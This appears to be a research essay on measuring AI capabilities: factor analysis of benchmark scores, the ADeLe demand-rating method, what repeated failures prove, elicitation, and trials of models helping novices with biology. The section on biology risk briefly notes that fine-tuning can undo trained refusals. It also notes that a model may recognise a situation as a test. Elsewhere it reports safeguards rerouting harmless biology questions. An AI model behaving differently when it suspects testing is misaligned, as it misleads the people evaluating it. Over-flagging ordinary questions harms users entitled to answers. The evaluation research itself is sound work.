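The ADeLe Team, whose method is described below, thinks researchers disagree about the number of factors partly because factor analysis misses abilities that all models share or all lack. Factor analysis works well for people because the structure of human abilities hardly changes and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Models change within months, and the benchmarks are often narrow. For example, Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came from models released between 2021 and early 2023, which still differed considerably in how well they predicted text. If all current models predict text well, the factor would disappear from new data. The number of factors could therefore fall even as models become more capable.

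Anwar et al. go too far in calling it inconsistent to say that models are jagged but have only one to three underlying abilities. If one component explains half the variance in scores, the other half can still come from uneven performance across tasks.

A different suspicion is that the general factor is only a stand-in for size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns examined this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of puzzle from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and a model's size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns's remedy is a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

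ability = w × log(number of parameters) + a part that size does not explain

score = L × ability + error

Here w is how strongly size affects an ability, and L is how strongly a puzzle depends on that ability. Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch AI's index. Three main factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond very roughly to simple counting and parsing, a feel for uses of language such as sarcasm, and keeping track of several steps.

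The results don't support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. The S-shaped curve without any information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split seems to come mostly from the curve. Size also still accounts for 38 to 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors. When Kearns left out one kind of puzzle at a time and predicted the scores on it, the average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

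Predictions from size alone did much worse, with an average error of 3.56, and were worse than Kearns's model on all 19 kinds of puzzle. So the factors contain something besides size. A link with size also isn't obviously a defect. If making a network larger makes it more able, a good measure of ability should rise with size.

Question 12 in the agenda is whether methods like these can discover a "basis" of capabilities. They reliably find a strong common factor, but what else they find depends on the models, the tests and even the shape of the curve.

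### Measuring the demands of each task

The alternative is to choose the abilities beforehand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026), using a method called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They rate what each test item demands, then work out what level of demand each model can meet.

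The ratings use 18 rubrics, which describe levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven rubrics cover skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more skill. An item in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away might be rated 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

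The researchers then gave the items to 15 models. For each ability, they kept only the items that demanded no other ability at a higher level, and plotted each model's success rate against the level demanded. A model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Repeating the hardest science items 500 times would lower its average score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on other models' results, so an ability that every model has still appears in every profile.

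Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item whose demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Comparing the two profiles ability by ability predicts failure and explains it, since the item needs level 4 of the second ability and the model has level 2. Comparing averages would suggest success, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is only 1.25.

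For their actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model on the items' 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with two programs that work from the text of the question, one using standard word vectors and the other a fine-tuned Llama model. The scores below (AUROC) are the chance that a program rates success as more likely on a randomly chosen item the model got right than on a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

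| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |

When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the demand-based program's score fell to 0.75 and the other two fell much further. The program is only slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama on new tasks, but people can understand its inputs. Once the items have been rated, it also trains in four seconds instead of 300 hours. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which does not mean that 88% of forecasts were right. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.85.

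The ratings also show what benchmarks test. A Chinese civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also requires much knowledge and other skills, while some tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were measuring with those the benchmarks did measure. Nine benchmarks had no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%, for SciBench. The standard is strict, since a benchmark can require an ability and still not count as measuring it if it covers too few levels of that ability. Even so, these results are a good reason not to assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests.

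### What the profiles can and cannot settle

Zhou and colleagues chose the dimensions in advance, so ADeLe still doesn't measure an ability missing from its rubrics. The rubrics also describe what people would expect to make an item hard. ADeLe probably wouldn't predict that the DeepSeek model counts even-length lists far better than odd-length ones, since both kinds of list seem to make the same demands. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters doesn't solve this problem, because the raters share the same expectations.

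The 15 models also date from early 2025 or before. The best of them already succeeded fairly often at level 5, and the collection has few items at that level, so today's models would probably need harder items. The team has called for new versions.

Other taxonomies have appeared since the agenda was published. The OECD published scales in 2025 on which experts assign levels to AI systems, and Google DeepMind proposed a list of abilities in March 2026. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice of list matters little if somebody then checks how well it predicts results. But Zhou and colleagues found that six of their dimensions predict success about as well as all of them, so good predictions can't show that the full list is right. Question 20 is also about which abilities depend on which. ADeLe groups related abilities, but this doesn't show that a model needs one ability before it can have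 another.

The evenness of a model's profile would directly measure its generality only if level 4 on one scale were as demanding as level 4 on another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which rates tasks on similar scales, warns against assuming this. The scale designers chose the levels by asking roughly how many people could meet them, from most adults at level 1 to a small minority at level 5. An even profile on such scales would mean that a model is about equally impressive by human standards in every area, which is useful to know but isn't generality in any absolute sense.

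ADeLe makes more progress on question 16, about generalisation across domains, because its forecasts remain fairly accurate on tasks left out of training. It also helps with question 18, about how to choose a few informative tests. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles after removing most items with redundant demands, and *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same scales to select small sets of test items.

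Questions 17 and 19 ask whether a model uses the same capability on two tasks, and whether researchers can find that capability inside the network. Correlated scores and matching demands can't show that the capability is the same, because a model may solve two similar tasks in different ways. Naganna and colleagues came closer to answering these questions by searching for neurons that a model uses for arithmetic in several formats, but all of their tasks were arithmetic.

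## Can tests show what a model is unable to do?

A developer who wants to release a model often has to argue that it cannot do something, such as help somebody make a weapon. Tests are much better at showing what a model can do. One working computer virus shows that a model can write them, but a hundred failed attempts may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers asked in the wrong way. Anwar and colleagues point out that prompting and fine-tuning often bring out unexpected abilities but cannot rigorously establish that an ability is absent. In question 11, they ask how anyone could prove absence without trying the model on every possible input.

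### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If testers see no success in n attempts, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. For large n this gives approximately

p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures, the success rate is probably below about 1%.

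A success rate below 1% can still matter. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would fail all 300 attempts 22% of the time, but someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. One success is enough for a person who can recognise it, for example because a program runs. Testers would need about three million attempts to lower the bound to one in a million.

The bound also holds only for the inputs and the elicitation that the testers used. If they draw questions at random from some set, the 1% is an average over that set, but a person looking for harmful help doesn't choose prompts at random. One model in Dai and Fan's counting test counted well past 50 letters when commas separated them, but fell far short of 50 with section signs. A tester who used only section signs could have run thousands of trials with 50 letters, obtained a tight bound, and still wrongly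 concluded that the model cannot count to 50.

Anwar and colleagues suggest getting around sampling with a mathematical guarantee that covers untested inputs, or with a search for the relevant circuit in the model. Neither method is close to working for anything as complicated as designing a weapon.

### Why scores mislead

Anwar et al. give four reasons why a benchmark may misestimate what a model can do. The most important one for claims that a model can't do something is that very different failures get the same score. Suppose a tester asks a model how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The model would score zero if it didn't know, if it knew but took the question to be about the history of the disease, or if it knew but refused because its developer trained it to.

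Anwar and colleagues call ignorance a capability failure and the misreading an intent-alignment failure, meaning that the model did not grasp or adopt what the person wanted. The refusal comes from safety training, which often suppresses an ability without removing it. Only ignorance is evidence that the model lacks the ability, since a clearer question might fix the misreading and a little fine-tuning might undo the refusal. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model was "trying" could exclude the other two answers, but the tester would still need a way to make the model try. Question 14 in the agenda concerns elicitation methods that would do this reliably.

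Benchmarks can also count one ability more than once. If Llama models do use one circuit for all three of Naganna and colleagues' arithmetic formats, high scores on all three would not be evidence of three separate abilities. A benchmark can also overestimate or underestimate a fragile ability, depending on which examples it uses. Qwen3-4B, for example, would probably do much worse on sums chosen to make the carries hard to estimate than on random sums.

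The remaining problem is that an average success rate is a poor guide to any single task. A model that averages 2% might solve every task 2% of the time, or it might always solve one task in fifty and never solve the others. With 100 attempts at each task, the first kind of model would solve about 87% of the tasks at least once, while the second would still solve only 2%. But if a dangerous task is among those the second model always solves, a user needs only one attempt at it.

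### Finding the step that fails

Question 13 is how to tell a missing ability from other causes of failure. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, attempt a related diagnosis for models that take images and video as well as text. They divide each task into steps, some of which depend on earlier ones. They then ask the model the same question with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with incorrect ones. They call the success rates the model's "natural", "intrinsic" and "resilience" capability at that step, respectively. If the correct answers help a lot, the earlier steps were the main problem. If the model still does badly even with them, it is probably weak at the step itself.

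They tested 12 models on 10 tasks with 46 steps and over 33,000 questions. The table covers the steps that depend on earlier ones.

| Kind of step | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability | Errors removed by correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about half |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Without help, the models looked worst at cognitive steps, which involve reasoning. When they were given the correct answers to earlier steps, they did second best at reasoning. One earlier step usually mattered far more than the others, and supplying the answer to that step alone gave 84% of the improvement. It was rarely the model's lowest-scoring step, so the testers could not have found it from the scores for each step.

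The 54% probably overstates the effect of earlier mistakes. Incorrect earlier answers also raised scores on cognitive steps in 10 of the 12 models. Wrong answers can't have repaired mistakes, so part of the benefit probably came from seeing how the problem breaks down into steps. The method distinguishes one missing ability from another, but it doesn't distinguish ignorance from a misread request or a refusal. It could still be useful for testing dangerous tasks, because it identifies the single piece of outside help that would let the model succeed, which a determined user might get elsewhere.

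### Did the ability exist before the test?

Stronger elicitation makes testers less likely to miss an ability, but it can also lead them to credit a model with an ability it lacked. Anwar and colleagues imagine a model that can add but not multiply. When a prompt explains, with worked examples, how to multiply by repeated addition, the model multiplies correctly. If the prompt taught the model to multiply, testers would be wrong to say that it had the ability all along.

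Anwar and colleagues suggest that information theory might help to separate abilities that a prompt reveals from those the model learns from it. One could ask how much of the method the prompt supplies. Most prompts fall somewhere between "Think step by step," which contains nothing about multiplication, and the worked examples, which contain the whole procedure. It is not obvious how much a prompt can supply before the ability counts as learned.

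Researchers have the same dispute about reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for answers that a program can check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that it creates new abilities. They made up four kinds of symbolic puzzle, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained small open models only on puzzles with a single operation, then tested them on puzzles with two to five. Of the puzzles that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, which they define as a success rate of at least one in eight. The average success rate on the newly solvable puzzles was 60%.

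Their explanation is that small improvements multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it gets five steps in a row right 0.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.24% of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 70%, it gets all five right about 17% of the time.

Wang and colleagues treat 128 failures as a sign that the model lacks the ability, but 128 attempts are too few to distinguish an absent ability from a very unreliable one. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would have a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. In their illustration, therefore, the ability was very unreliable before training rather than absent.

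Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They compared the internal activity of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after post-training, then added an adapted version of the difference to the activity of a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been post-trained. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3% without further training, compared with 67.8% for its post-trained version.

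That last comparison is less impressive than it looks. The smaller post-trained model scored 75.6% on the same test, so the larger one's 67.8% seems oddly low. The rise of ten points is better evidence that the larger model had some unused ability. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that the method did little for a small Gemma 2 model, and concluded that the model largely lacked the ability. But this conclusion again rests on a failure to elicit the ability, and a different adjustment might have worked.

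The two results are compatible. Training may make existing steps more reliable, and whether a reliable chain of old steps counts as a new ability depends on the definition. For a safety judgment, how little work the change takes matters more than the definition. Wang and colleagues trained their models for only 100 training steps. A developer who had reported 128 failures beforehand would have been right about that version of the model but wrong about what a user could soon train it to do. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had done well, so fine-tuning a model to show one ability may hide another.

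### Dividing the credit between a model and its tools

When a model works with tools, its successes are produced by the whole system, which raises a similar question about how much the model itself contributed. Anwar and colleagues suggest borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join.

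Suppose a model alone solves 20 tasks, a tool alone solves none, and together they solve 60.

| Order of joining | Added by the model | Added by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then tool | 20 | 40 |
| Tool, then model | 60 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 20 |

The model therefore gets credit for 40 tasks and the tool for 20. But the formula splits credit evenly for the 40 tasks that need both only because it treats both as equally necessary, and nobody has examined how the system solved those tasks. The division also depends on what counts as a member. If the tool consists of two programs that are useless without each other, and each counts separately, the model's share of the same system's results falls from 40 to about 33. The core, another game theory concept that Anwar and colleagues mention, is even less specific here because it allows any division that gives the model at least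 20 tasks and the tool at least none.

A developer who wants to know what harm is possible needs the figure of 60 more than the 40. They would also need to know how many tasks the same model could solve with a better tool, which they can't work out from the current total, however they divide it.

### The case of biology

These difficulties all arise in testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons. The best models outscore experts on multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology, which might suggest that they could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, in which scientists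 alter a genetic sequence and study the result. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that relied on the internet or one that could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks and gave everyone four hours of training in using them. The classifiers that normally block dangerous requests were off.

The models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of the tasks. This is good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerated how much those models could help a beginner, but much weaker evidence that they could not help at all. If 10% of people succeeded without a model and 20% with one, a trial with two equal groups of this size would miss the difference about six times in ten. The trial also measured what beginners and models achieved together, so some failures may have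 come from beginners who didn't know what to ask. The models date from mid-2025, so we can learn little from the result about models from late 2026.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for its newer models. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

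In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence from an exercise in which people used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited studies that had little to do with the problem.

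In these results, the model saves experts a lot of time but doesn't replace their judgment, which fits Anthropic's decision. The results are also largely people's estimates. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the decision on the previous version relied heavily on exercises with human participants, and found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Any such result is harder to interpret when the model identifies its situation as a possible test.

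Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He also expects somebody to find a way around the models' present weaknesses eventually, and doubts that this kind of testing would give warning beforehand. His doubt seems justified, because an exercise can measure what people achieve with the methods they have, but a sudden jump might come from a method that none of them has thought of.

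### Can a safety margin take the place of a definition?

A developer might reply that it can make good decisions without settling what a capability is. Engineers don't know exactly what load would break a bridge, so they build it to carry far more than the load they expect. Anthropic similarly introduced protections against new weapons with Mythos 5 although it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, as *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

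The reply supports adding safeguards, which can be right whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. It is less useful for deciding how large the margin should be. An engineer knows the expected load in tonnes and roughly how much the strength of steel varies. A developer cannot use a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 in the same way without knowing whether the danger begins at 4 or at 9. The margin also has to cover the largest improvement that a new prompt, tool or round of training could bring, and in Wang and colleagues' puzzles some success rates rose from zero in 128 attempts to well over half. A developer does not need a full definition of capability, but it does need a scale that tracks danger and some limit on how far a model can move along it.

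The essay on thresholds proposes intermediate warning levels, which would help if models improve gradually. The developer would state beforehand which precaution it would take for each test result, and would track how far models remove the obstacles that stop people from making weapons. A sudden jump in capability could still pass several levels at once.

Wide margins also affect harmless requests. Fable 5 switched users to a less capable model when its safeguards flagged a biology question, including everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. An update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That is a clear improvement if nearly all the switches it removed were false alarms. But to identify the false alarms, Anthropic still had to judge how much the model could help with a dangerous request.
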